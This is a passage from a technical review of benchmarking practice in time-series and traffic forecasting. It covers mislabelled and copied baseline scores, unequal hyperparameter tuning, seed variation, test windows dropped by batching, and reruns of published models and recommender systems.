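He also found "historical averages" that averaged only the last few readings. In a rush hour, such an average can be worse than persistence. If traffic rises steadily by two vehicles every five minutes, the mean of the last twelve five-minute readings is 6.5 steps behind the next reading, so the forecast is 13 vehicles too low. Persistence is one step behind, so its forecast is only two vehicles too low. A true historical average would include the usual rise. The historical average in the CCRNN paper also used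 only the last few readings.

Rodrigues's table lists an MAE of 33.73 for ARIMA on PEMS04, a figure he copied from an earlier paper. That is 21% higher than the error of the AR(12) that Martin and colleagues fitted, even though an AR(12) is a type of ARIMA model. The table does not give the ARIMA model's order, so a reader cannot tell whether it used too few past readings or had some other problem. D²STGNN's improvement would be 46% if measured against this entry.

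Strictly speaking, these labels are not wrong, because ARIMA(1,0,0) belongs to the ARIMA family and "historical average" has no standard definition. One extra line in the paper would prevent the confusion by giving the three order numbers for ARIMA, or the formula and training period for an average. Moretti and colleagues propose a standard form, the forecasting model card, for recording such choices.

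### Scores copied from earlier papers

Copying a score saves the work of rerunning a model, but it also preserves any mistake in the earlier run. The five papers that give Graph WaveNet the same MAE on PEMS04, 25.45, probably inherited one poor run in this way. Shao and colleagues trace the gap between such scores and their own reruns to several small differences in code:

- **Scaling.** Some researchers rescale the data to a fixed range, while most subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which generally gives lower errors.
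- **Missing values.** Most researchers exclude abnormal values from the training error. Some leave them in, and the network then learns partly from false readings.
- **Averaging.** Some code computes an error for each batch of test examples and averages the batch errors.

The third difference can change a score even when the forecasts are identical. Suppose one batch has 100 valid readings with an average error of 2 mph, and another has 10 valid readings with an average error of 6 mph. The average error over all readings is 2.4 mph, but the average of the two batch errors is 4 mph.

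Copying scores can exaggerate the advantage of a simple method as well as that of a new network, and it did so in Rodrigues's results. On PEMS04, HA+LR beat the copied DCRNN scores on all three measures. Compared with the scores that Shao and colleagues obtained by rerunning DCRNN, its MAE and RMSE are higher (20.03 against 19.66 and 32.73 against 31.18), and only its MAPE is still slightly lower. The change is larger for Graph WaveNet, where HA+LR's MAE is 20% below the copied figure but 7% above the rerun figure.

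There is a good argument for copying a score reported by the model's own developers, because they know how to tune the model and want it to do well, whereas a rival's rerun may be careless. Copying also saves computing time, and some researchers say openly that they do it. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, attributes its baseline results for single-series forecasts to Zeng and colleagues. Copying is riskier when the score comes from a third party or a slightly different protocol. Moretti and colleagues would allow it only where the evaluation is certain to be identical, for example on a shared benchmark platform. Researchers could check copied scores with little extra computing by rerunning one or two of the models.

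### Unequal tuning

Better tuning can make one of two identical models look superior. Suppose researchers propose a model that is no better than the baseline. For both, randomly chosen settings give errors that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The researchers try one setting for the baseline and n settings for their own model, and they report the lowest error for each. The baseline's expected error is μ, while their own model's is μ − cσ, where c grows with n:

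| Settings tried (n) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.16 | 2.51 |

If the mean error is 20 vehicles and the standard deviation is 0.6, the best of 100 tries has an expected error of 20 − 2.51 × 0.6 ≈ 18.5. The researchers would report a 7.5% improvement for a model with no advantage. Ten tries would give about 60% of that gain, so even modest tuning of the baseline removes most of the distortion.

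This calculation probably overstates the effect in practice. Careful researchers choose settings on validation data, and the setting that does best there will not always do best on the test data. If validation and test errors have a correlation of 0.8 across settings, the expected gain from 100 tries falls from 2.5 to 2.0 standard deviations. Also, a baseline's developers have already tuned its published settings, sometimes on the same dataset, so those settings are not a random draw.

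A long search can even raise the test error by favouring settings that happen to suit the validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measured this effect on classification tasks. Where the effect occurred, it was about 3.4 times as large for a neural network as for a penalised linear model, and nearly nine times as large for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The effect was about a third smaller with 5,000 examples than with 500. The standard traffic datasets have many more examples, but these overlap heavily and come from only two to six months of recordings.

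### Experiments that vary the tuning

A few studies deliberately vary the amount of tuning. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. With up to 16 tries, the optimizer Adam did better on average on classification tasks when the researchers tuned only its learning rate than when they tuned all its settings. With more tries, tuning all the settings gave better results on several tasks. A ranking can therefore depend on the size of the search, even if every method gets the same number of tries.

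*Tabular Data Generation Models* (2024) compared neural networks that generate artificial tables of data, running each with its developers' settings and again after extensive tuning. Tuning made every network's artificial rows harder to tell from real ones, and the gains were statistically significant for TVAE and CTGAN but not for TabDDPM and TabSyn. Published settings can therefore understate how well a baseline performs, especially on new data.

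Chance also affects how models rank. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), the ranking could change between 30 repeated runs, even though every model was properly tuned on validation data. A small lead after one hyperparameter search may therefore disappear if the search is repeated.

Tuning can also affect how well simple methods perform. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression beat iTransformer and Chronos Base, a forecasting model pretrained on many series.

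*Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath et al., 2024) gives a medical example, a published neural network that predicted which COVID-19 patients would die. Only 1.83% of the patients died, so a model could be 98% accurate by predicting that everyone survives. The network's developers had accounted for this imbalance in their own model but not in the baselines. Wolfrath and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gave each death about 54 times the weight of a survival. The network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than a survivor about 70% of the time, and the weighted regression did so about 83% of the time. The regression was slightly less accurate overall, but it identified about 1.5 times as many deaths.

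Fixing a weak baseline does not always change the conclusion. Minnick and colleagues first ran their regression on all neurons with a fixed, very small penalty on large weights. It fitted the training data perfectly, but its predictions had a correlation of −0.015 with later activity. Tuning the penalty for each session raised the correlation only to 0.023, still far below that of every deep model.

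### Equal tuning in long-term forecasting

The most thorough test of equal tuning is in long-term forecasting, where models typically predict 96 to 720 steps ahead. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) compared DLinear with four newer networks: PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer. PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer had each achieved the lowest MSE in more than 80% of the comparisons in the papers that introduced them.

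Brigato and colleagues tuned every model on each task with a search of 40 trials over the lookback, learning rate and network size. They chose the settings on validation data and trained the final models with three seeds. The five models' average MSE ranks across 14 datasets ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, close to the 3 that each would average if they were equally good. DLinear had the worst average rank but still beat each of the other four on six or seven of the 14 datasets.

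If each new model had clearly improved on the previous ones, the newest should have ranked well ahead of DLinear. Forty tries may be too few for the more complex networks, but on the three groups of datasets where Brigato and colleagues could check, the errors they measured were similar to or lower than those in the original papers. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) extended the work to eight models and about 5,000 training runs, and again found that small changes to the set-up can change which model seems best.

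Their results also show how much a single setting can matter. On the Weather dataset, DLinear's MSE for forecasts 96 steps ahead was 0.198 with the standard settings and 0.168 after tuning, a reduction of 15%. Some earlier papers reported 0.195 or 0.196 with the standard settings, and others reported 0.176 with tuned ones.

Much of this difference may come from the lookback. TimesNet's developers had earlier given every method the last 96 readings to make the comparison fair, and other researchers adopted the same rule. But Zeng and colleagues had already warned that DLinear underfits with fewer than 336 readings, so this uniform rule can put it at a disadvantage. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) found in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that leaving the lookback untuned can reverse the ranking of models, and they recommend tuning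 it for each task.

The choice of datasets can have a similar effect. Across all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an average MSE of 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the next-best model. Most of that lead came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings. Without it, the averages of iTransformer, TimeXer, PatchTST and DLinear were between 0.48 and 0.51. Brigato and colleagues also tested leaving out one forecast horizon at a time on six datasets. Three different models, including DLinear, came first depending on which horizon they omitted.

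Tuning every method equally takes a lot of time and computation, and researchers have a fair reason to put more effort into a new model, since nobody knows its best settings yet. As a practical compromise, Shao and colleagues start from each baseline's published settings and adjust the learning rate and similar options until the baseline does at least as well as in its original paper. This rule catches a bad run, but not a baseline that its own developers undertuned. Reporting the number of settings tried for each method would at least let readers judge that risk.

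### Shared or separate parameters

Two models with the same inputs and equal tuning can still differ in ways that have little to do with the idea under test, such as whether the series share parameters. A global model uses the same parameters for every series, and a local model has a separate set for each. A hybrid model shares most of its parameters but keeps a few for each series, as STID does with its node labels. Sharing gives each parameter more data to learn from, but it works best if the series behave alike.

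According to Moretti and colleagues, papers often do not mention this choice, and readers can find it only in the code. They tested its effect by adding or removing the series-specific parameters of several models. Here are the errors (MSE) of two of them on Electricity, the hourly consumption of 321 customers:

| Version | TimeMixer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: TimeMixer hybrid, iTransformer global | 0.151 | 0.154 |
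| Both global | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Both hybrid | 0.151 | 0.139 |

In their original versions, TimeMixer has a 2% lower error than iTransformer. When both models are of the same type, iTransformer has the lower error, by 14% if both are global and by 8% if both are hybrid. A researcher who compared only the original versions could easily attribute TimeMixer's lower error to its method of processing time, when it came from a few extra parameters per series.

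Series-specific parameters do not always help. On Traffic, which records how busy the road is at 862 sensors in the San Francisco area, they raised iTransformer's error from 0.409 to 0.435. Sharing parameters across series may help more on Traffic because its sensors all measure the same quantity.

A linear baseline can be weak or strong depending on whether researchers fit one global model to all variables or a separate local model to each. The Weather dataset contains 21 different measurements, and researchers usually fit one global model to all of them. With 336 past readings and 96 future steps, a global linear regression has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights, while local regressions have 677,376 in total. Moretti and colleagues got an MSE of 0.174 with the global version and 0.144 with the local one, a reduction of 17%. The local regression had a lower MSE than every deep model in that comparison,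 including PatchTST at 0.148, although PatchTST had the lower MAE. On Traffic, the global regression did better than the local one, but its error of 0.410 was still well above PatchTST's 0.345.

They also tested iTransformer's supposedly distinctive part, the attention layer that combines information from different series. They replaced it with a small network that processes each series separately. The error was practically unchanged on Electricity and Weather, slightly lower on Traffic and 7% lower on Solar, so the model's accuracy in these tests did not depend on the attention layer.

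Comparing complete systems is fine for choosing one to use if users need accurate forecasts and do not care which component produces them. Competitions between complete systems have also helped machine learning progress, as Moretti and colleagues acknowledge. But to support a claim about a particular component, researchers need to change that component and keep everything else the same. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) does this on a large scale with TSCOMP, a benchmark that evaluates the separate components of forecasting models.

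## What happens when published code is rerun

To compare a published model with a new baseline fairly, researchers usually have to run the model again themselves. A rerun has four steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Obtain the code and data. The developers may not have released them, or the released data may differ from those in the paper.
2. Recreate the environment, meaning the software versions, hardware and settings of the original run. Even with the same seed, training can produce a different model.
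3. Match the reported score. If the errors differ, the cause may be the settings, the protocol or a fault in the code.
4. Add the new baseline under the same protocol, tune it, and score both methods with the same code.

Researchers who skip the third step cannot tell whether a poor score reflects the model or a mistake of their own.

### Missing code and incomplete data

Many studies cannot be rerun because their code or data is not public. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *LibCity* that fewer than 30% of the papers in 11 leading conferences and journals came with public code and data. Their software reimplements 65 models for urban forecasting, partly to address this shortage.

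Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, had a similar experience with recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They collected 18 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed deep-learning recommenders. Where code or data were missing, they wrote to the developers and waited 30 days. They counted only 7 of the 18 papers as reproducible, meaning that the code ran with minimal changes and at least one of the paper's datasets was available with a known training and test split.

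Researchers can sometimes rebuild a dataset from public records, but the result may not match the original. When Patel rebuilt the London crash data used in the STZITD-GNN paper, 99.97% of the daily crash counts were zero, compared with 95.7–96.7% in the paper. The share of non-zero counts is therefore more than a hundred times larger in the original. Patel checked the crash-rate formula, how road segments were merged and the evaluation protocol, but could not explain the difference.

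A download can also fail without an error message. Patel's map server cut off large files while appearing to deliver them in full. For one borough, the list of shops, schools and similar places lacked a category on four attempts, and the truncated file held 24% of the data. Patel's software now checks each file for missing categories and unusually few entries.

### Chickenpox cases as weekly changes

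Martin and colleagues found that PyTorch Geometric Temporal, a widely used software library, supplies the Chickenpox and PedalMe datasets as differences between successive values, which users may not expect. If a region has 40, 44, 43, 49 and 52 cases in five weeks, the file contains 4, −1, 6 and 3. A forecast change of 2 for the next week then means 54 cases. The changes would be the same if every count were 200 higher, so a model that receives only the last four changes has no information about whether cases are currently high or low.

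Differencing is a normal part of ARIMA and helps with data that have a trend, but it also weakens slow patterns and amplifies fast ones. For a wave that advances by ω radians per step, differencing multiplies the variance by 4 sin²(ω/2). A yearly cycle in weekly data has ω = 2π/52, so differencing leaves about 1.5% of its variance. Differencing quadruples the variance of a pattern that alternates up and down every week.

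Martin and colleagues trained 11 graph networks and two ARIMA models on both versions of Chickenpox. They compared each model's test error with its training error, since a large gap can be a sign of overfitting. The table shows how far the test error was above the training error. A negative number means the test error was lower.

| Model | Original counts | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| GConvGRU | +11.4% | +24.7% |
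| DCRNN | +8.6% | +21.8% |
| TDE-GNN | −7.5% | −5.9% |
| ARIMA | +30.3% | +29.4% |
| ARIMA + Fourier terms | +31.4% | +29.7% |

The gap was larger on the differences than on the original counts for all 11 networks, and slightly smaller for the two ARIMA models. According to the paper's text, the gap grew for 12 of the 13 models, but this does not match its table. The gap is an imperfect measure of overfitting because it also depends on how hard the test year is to predict. On the original counts, six of the networks had a lower error in the test year than in training, so that year was probably easier to predict than average.

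ARIMA with yearly Fourier terms beats the best graph network by 7% on the differenced data but by 3% on the original counts, so part of its lead may come from how the library stores the data. Martin and colleagues recommend using the original counts in future, although new scores would then not be comparable with the many published ones.

### The same seed can give different scores

Training a network repeatedly can give different results even when a seed fixes its starting weights. Patel trained the same crash network three times with one seed, and it scored 0.755, 0.832 and 0.845 on the same two-week window. On a window from another borough, three repeats gave exactly the same result.

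Patel attributes the variation to the graphics card, which adds the numbers from neighbouring nodes in no fixed order. The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real rounding errors are much smaller, but they can grow over hundreds of passes through the training data.

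The crash score magnifies such differences. More than 94% of road segments had no recent crash, so the network rates many of them almost equally, and a tiny change can reorder them. The score is the average of the daily hit rates over at most 14 days. If a day has only one crash, moving that crash's segment into or out of the top 20% changes the score by at least 7 points. The 9-point spread may therefore come from only a few crashes.

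Other networks can be fully repeatable. When Ghaffari, Pirttikangas and Gilman (2026) repeated a training run of their own traffic model on the same hardware and software in *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting*, the errors matched to four decimal places at every stage. Patel recommends turning on the software's deterministic mode by default, but left it off in the crash study because the new scores would not have been comparable with the earlier ones.

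### Different seeds

Variation between seeds is usually a larger problem. Across five seeds, STZITD-GNN's scores on Patel's data spanned 18.2, 20.8 and 35.7 points in the three boroughs, compared with about 4 points for Patel's own network. One run in Westminster scored 42.6%, while a random ranking scores about 20%.

Patel's network led the other network in both Lambeth and Westminster, but a single seed gave a misleading estimate of the size of its lead. In Lambeth, the lead was 18.5 points with one seed but averaged 9.6 points over five. In Westminster, it was 8.0 points with one seed but averaged 13.6 over five.

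For smaller effects, even the direction can depend on the random seed. Patel tested whether nine years of crash history worked better than five. In Lambeth, the five seeds gave changes of +0.27, +1.53, −0.72, −1.79 and −1.58 points. A single run could have suggested a useful gain, but the average over all runs and boroughs was −0.12 points, which is not significantly different from zero.

An average can also hide failed runs. If four runs score 73% and one scores 43%, the mean is 67%, which doesn't represent any of the runs. Patel found that for some designs about one run in five failed this way, and considers the failure rate more informative than the mean.

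Training can also fail for traffic-forecasting networks. Ghaffari and colleagues ran eight published networks with three seeds each on six datasets. The standard deviation of the MAE was mostly below 0.2, but on PEMS07 StemGNN had an MAE of 33.47 with a standard deviation of 7.32, because two of its three runs stopped improving early.

### Matching the published score

Rodrigues could not complete the third step for SZ-taxi because the released T-GCN code did not reproduce the published error values. He does not say how much the results differed, in which direction, or why. The developers might have used different settings or another version of the data, for example.

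He used the scores from his own run, which is reasonable because anyone can check them. But HA+LR's win in every comparison on this dataset depends on that choice. If the published errors were lower than the rerun's by more than HA+LR's margin, about 23% on MAE and 16–17% on RMSE, HA+LR would lose to T-GCN's published results. The count of wins that excludes SZ-taxi is therefore safer.

Sometimes a published score comes from a different test setup than the one other papers use. Ghaffari and colleagues found that the original StemGNN experiments used the speeds in PEMS04, while other papers forecast its vehicle counts. The experiments also used a smaller version of PEMS07 with 228 detectors, forecasts only three steps ahead, and error measures that included missing readings. A rerun under the usual protocol will not match these scores even if the code runs correctly.

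In other cases it is unclear which model produced the score. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) examined the code of 16 small models for long-term forecasting. One of them, PhaseFormer, has about 1,200 parameters for most datasets, according to its paper. For Traffic, the released script builds networks with about 39,000 or 276,000 parameters, depending on the horizon. Ait Yahia and colleagues could not work out which version produced the published Traffic scores. They call this a reproducibility gap and do not claim that the scores are wrong.

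### Scores from standard benchmark suites

Standard suites avoid some of these problems by running every model with the same code. When Shao and colleagues reran Graph WaveNet and DCRNN in BasicTS+, the errors on both PEMS04 and PEMS08 were lower than in any of the ten papers they had checked. On PEMS08, the rerun gave an MAE of 14.67 for Graph WaveNet, compared with 15.07 to 20.30 in the papers, and 15.23 for DCRNN, compared with 16.82 to 18.22. According to Ghaffari and colleagues, LibCity has also documented substantial deviations from published scores.

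A shared pipeline does not always get the best results from each model, however. Ghaffari and colleagues also ran every model through one pipeline, but their DCRNN errors were higher than those in BasicTS+ on all five datasets the two comparisons share. Both comparisons report MAE over twelve steps and exclude missing readings.

| Dataset | DCRNN, Shao and colleagues | DCRNN, Ghaffari and colleagues | Difference |
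|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.03 | 3.59 | 18% |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.59 | 2.03 | 28% |
| PEMS04 | 19.66 | 20.71 | 5% |
| PEMS07 | 21.16 | 30.43 | 44% |
| PEMS08 | 15.23 | 15.64 | 3% |

Whether a linear regression beats DCRNN on PEMS07 depends on which rerun of DCRNN is used. Martin and colleagues fitted a linear regression, an AR(12) with Fourier terms, that has an MAE of 24.52. This is 19% below DCRNN's error in one rerun and 16% above it in the other.

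Tuning is a likely reason for the difference. Shao and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and similar settings for each dataset. Ghaffari and colleagues kept each model's published learning rate because they thought a uniform rate would disadvantage some models. They combined these rates with their own training schedule, which may not suit DCRNN. Its developers reported an MAE of 2.77 at 15 minutes and 3.60 at one hour on METR-LA, so the average over the hour should be well below 3.60. An average of 3.59 suggests that at least one of the three runs went badly.

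Comparing the result with the developers' own score would catch a run like this, but only on datasets the developers used. For DCRNN, these are METR-LA and PEMS-BAY.

### Test windows that the code leaves out

Even if a rerun matches the published score, both may contain the same error. In the best-documented example, from long-term forecasting, testing code processes the test windows in batches to save time, and the last batch is usually incomplete. Some code discards that batch, so the score depends on the batch size.

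*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how discarding the last, incomplete batch affects test errors on ETTh2, which contains hourly data from an electricity transformer. The test set has 2,880 hours and each forecast covers 336, which gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows. With a batch size of 128, the code scores 19 full batches and discards the remaining 113 windows. The table gives the test errors of PatchTST, DLinear and FEDformer, an older Transformer model.

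| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer has the lowest error when the code scores every window, but PatchTST's error is lower once the batch size reaches 64. At a batch size of 512, PatchTST's error is 17% below its true value. A researcher could therefore beat a score copied from another paper just by choosing a larger batch.

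The effect is large because the final windows are unusually hard to predict. Assuming the batch size did not change the forecasts, PatchTST's average error was about 1.40 on the last 113 windows and 0.375 on all the others. FEDformer's error on the same 113 windows was about 0.84. These windows start within five days of each other, so a few unusual days determine which model ranks first.

Ait Yahia and colleagues trace the fault to the code of Informer, an early transformer for long-term forecasting, which other researchers then reused. When they checked the 16 repositories in September 2026, six still discarded test windows by default. The developers of one, xPatch, say they keep the setting to match published baselines, and they report corrected results separately. Rescoring the baselines on every window would be a better solution, but the developers' choice is understandable because a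 model scored on every window would look worse than baselines scored only on the easier ones.

The same fault would matter less on the standard traffic datasets. The PEMS04 test set has about 3,400 windows, so with a batch size of 64 the fault would discard less than 2% of them.

### Invalid numbers that look like perfect scores

Ghaffari and colleagues found a different fault in the released code of TESTAM, a traffic-forecasting model that combines several smaller networks, called experts. During training, the code sets the worst expert's loss to zero, then divides each expert's loss by the sum of the remaining losses. If those are also zero, the code divides zero by zero, which gives NaN, a value that marks an invalid number.

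NaN then spreads through the calculation to the error measure, which replaces it with zero as a way of handling missing readings. Because zero is the lowest possible error, the code can save the broken model as the best one so far. Ghaffari and colleagues added checks that prevent this without changing the method. With the corrected code, TESTAM had the lowest or joint-lowest MAE of the single models on four of the six datasets, so the fault does not explain its accuracy.

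### Simple baselines for recommender systems

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues carried out the fourth step, adding baselines, on the seven recommenders they could reproduce. They separated each model's training code from its evaluation code, then used the evaluation code for the baselines too. They ran the neural networks with their published settings for each dataset and tried 35 settings for each tunable baseline.

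One baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. It treats two items as similar if many of the same people chose them. RP³β follows random paths from a user to the items they chose, then to other users who chose those items, and then to those users' other items, giving less weight to popular items.

The table gives the results for one of the networks, CMN. In each test, the researchers hid one item that a user had chosen. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the hidden item was among the top five recommendations.

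| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |
| ItemKNN | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
| RP³β | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
| CMN | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |

On CiteULike-a and Pinterest, RP³β is only about 2% better than CMN, but it is much simpler. On Epinions, CMN outperforms the other personalised methods but does worse than recommending the same popular items to everyone, a baseline the original CMN paper did not include. Choices on Epinions are concentrated on a few items, which helps any method that favours popular ones.

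Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh clearly beat these baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi, 2019), reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks. All the networks date from 2015 to 2018, so these counts are weak evidence about newer recommenders. The counts also exclude papers without working code, whose networks might perform better or worse.

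### Design decisions in a second borough

A rerun on the original data cannot show whether a result holds elsewhere. Patel checked this with further tests of 11 design decisions that had made a significant difference to the crash network in one London borough. The difference persisted for four of them. The table gives the change in score, in points, for six of the decisions.

| Design decision | First borough | Retest | Patel's verdict |
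|---|---|---|---|
| Two graph layers instead of one | −26.5 | −43.2 | Replicated |
| Long crash history | +15.9 | +9.7 | Replicated |
| Adding the class of road | −6.9 | +2.3 | Reversed |
| Replacing each input by its rank | +5.8 | −39.7 | Reversed |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | +2.5 | −0.6 | Failed |
| Different layer widths | +1.5 | −10.0 | Failed |

Some of the effects could be expected to shrink, because Patel retested only decisions that had looked significant, and luck had probably helped some of them. But four of the seven decisions that failed the retest had the opposite effect the second time. The effects of weight decay and the layer widths also changed sign, although Patel does not count them as reversals. The rank transformation gave the best result of any experiment in the first borough and the worst in the second.

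The size of an effect only partly predicted whether it would pass the retest. All four effects below 4 points, the typical variation between seeds, failed, as did three of the seven larger ones.

The study is a limited test of earlier work because most of the decisions concern Patel's own network and the rebuilt data have far more zeros than the original. With so few crashes to learn from, STZITD-GNN may be less stable than it was on its developers' data. Its results vary widely between seeds, which is a good reason to ask for several seeds in any crash study but does not show that the published score came from a lucky run.

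## Testing what the deep model adds

Two methods with the same average error may have learned different things. Suppose the true counts in two hours are 10 and 20, and one method forecasts 12 and 22 while another forecasts 8 and 18. Both have an MAE of 2, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right. Two methods can also learn the same thing, as when a network trains for hours to learn a daily pattern that a simple method computes directly.

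Researchers have four main ways to find out what a deep model contributes. They can measure how much information neighbouring nodes hold, train a network only on what a simple forecast missed, change one ingredient of a model at a time, or generate artificial data whose true structure they know.

### How much the neighbours reveal

Martin and colleagues measured the signal in nine datasets before comparing models. The temporal correlation of node i at lag τ relates its value to its own value τ steps earlier:

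Corr(yᵢ(t), yᵢ(t−τ))

For the neighbours, they first form a weighted sum of the connected nodes' values, nᵢ(t) = Σ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t), and then compute the spatial correlation:

Corr(yᵢ(t), nᵢ(t−τ))

A high spatial correlation is weak evidence that a graph will help, because neighbouring detectors share the same rush hours and their readings may only repeat what a node's own reading shows. The partial spatial correlation removes this overlap in three steps:

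1. Fit a straight line that predicts yᵢ(t) from yᵢ(t−τ), and keep the misses.
2. Fit another that predicts nᵢ(t−τ) from yᵢ(t−τ), and keep those misses.
3. Compute the correlation between the two sets of misses.

For example, suppose a detector's reading has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous reading and 0.8 with its neighbours' previous readings, and those two earlier quantities have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The partial spatial correlation is

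(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.15

The neighbours therefore explain only about 2% (0.15²) of the variance that the detector's own reading leaves unexplained, even though the plain spatial correlation was 0.8.

Temporal and spatial correlations are strong in the six traffic datasets and fade most slowly in the four flow datasets. The partial spatial correlation is fairly small but persists over many lags. WikiMaths has a weekly cycle, and PedalMe is too short to show a clear pattern.

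The correlations in the chickenpox data depend on whether the original counts or the weekly changes are used. The original counts have strong temporal correlations for up to 12 weeks and a visible partial spatial correlation over the same period. The weekly changes have a strong negative correlation from one week to the next and little other correlation. Differencing alone can produce this negative correlation, because an unusually high week appears as a rise followed by a fall. If the counts varied independently around a constant level, successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5.

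The partial spatial correlation can overstate what neighbours add, because it accounts for only one of the node's own past values. At a lag of an hour, it ignores the eleven more recent readings that a forecaster would also have. It also ignores the time of day. It can understate the neighbours' value too, because it captures only linear relationships with directly connected nodes and depends on having the right graph. If a queue downstream and heavy traffic upstream affect a detector in opposite ways, adding the two readings may hide both effects.

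### Looking for patterns in the errors

Another approach is to check whether a model's errors still contain a pattern. Zambon and Alippi (2023), in *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data*, compare the signs of errors at neighbouring nodes at the same time, and at the same node at consecutive times. If the errors are unrelated, about half the pairs should have matching signs. With equal weights, the test statistic is

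(matching pairs − opposite pairs) / √(all pairs)

If 550 of 1,000 pairs match, the statistic is 100/√1,000 ≈ 3.2. Chance alone would produce a value beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so the model has probably missed something. The method also scores individual nodes and periods, which helps locate the problem. Because it uses only signs, it can handle missing readings and sensors with very different error sizes.

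The test requires errors centred on zero. If a model forecasts too low everywhere, most pairs of errors have the same sign even if the errors are otherwise unrelated. Zambon and Alippi note that the test does not measure how much a model could improve. Some patterns in the errors are of no use for forecasting. For example, an accident after the last reading can cause similar errors at two detectors, but no method could have predicted it.

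### Training a network on what the linear forecast missed

A more direct test gives a network the linear forecast and trains it to correct the errors:

final forecast = linear forecast + network's correction

Martin and colleagues did this for traffic, using Graph WaveNet and their regression, an AR(12) model with Fourier terms. The network receives the regression's recent errors, and its last layers also receive the regression's forecast for the next step. The table gives MAEs averaged over the hour.

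| Dataset | Regression alone | Graph WaveNet alone | Combined | Combined vs Graph WaveNet | D²STGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.75 | 3.03 | 3.06 | +1.1% | 2.88 |
| PEMS-BAY | 2.07 | 1.59 | 1.60 | +0.6% | 1.52 |
| PEMS03 | 17.08 | 14.59 | 14.38 | −1.4% | 14.63 |
| PEMS04 | 22.01 | 18.80 | 18.46 | −1.8% | 18.32 |
| PEMS07 | 24.52 | 20.44 | 20.21 | −1.1% | 19.49 |
| PEMS08 | 17.90 | 14.67 | 13.95 | −4.9% | 14.10 |

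The combined model's error is 16–23% lower than that of the regression alone, so the deep model picks up patterns that the linear forecast misses. These may come from the graph or from nonlinear behavior within a node.

Adding the regression to Graph WaveNet helped much less than adding Graph WaveNet to the regression. It lowered the error on the four flow datasets but slightly raised it on the two speed datasets. According to the paper's text, the combined networks consistently beat the other models, but in its table they do so only on PEMS03 and PEMS08. D²STGNN has a lower error on the other four datasets, and STID also does better on PEMS04 and PEMS07.

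Differences of 1–2% are hard to interpret here because the scores for Graph WaveNet alone come from BasicTS+, while those for the combined model come from Martin and colleagues' own code. The network in the combined model may also indirectly receive two hours of history instead of one, because computing the regression's error twelve steps ago requires the twelve readings before that. A fairer comparison would run Graph WaveNet alone in the same code with two hours of input.

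The paper's abstract says that the linear errors help graph networks particularly on the non-traffic datasets. The results do not support this either. These are the mean squared errors there:

| Model | Chickenpox | PedalMe | WikiMaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA + Fourier terms | 0.728 | 1.556 | 0.470 |
| GConvGRU (graph network) | 0.779 | 1.372 | 0.443 |
| GConvGRU + ARIMA | 0.779 | 1.632 | 0.446 |
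| GConvGRU + ARIMA + Fourier terms | 0.722 | 1.478 | 0.438 |
| LSTM | 0.825 | 1.405 | 0.504 |
| LSTM + ARIMA + Fourier terms | 0.713 | 1.516 | 0.443 |

ARIMA without Fourier terms did not help the graph network on any of the three datasets. With Fourier terms, it reduced the graph network's error on Chickenpox by 7%, but the combination was less than 1% better than seasonal ARIMA alone. The LSTM, which does not use a graph, benefited more. With the seasonal ARIMA forecast, it had the lowest error on Chickenpox and matched GConvGRU on WikiMaths.

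### Correcting and averaging the Shanghai bike forecasts

Pang and colleagues ran a similar test on bikes around Shanghai's metro stations. Their statistical method and their LSTM had almost the same error, so they trained a second LSTM to correct the statistical forecast. The second LSTM's corrections started at zero, and training penalised large ones.

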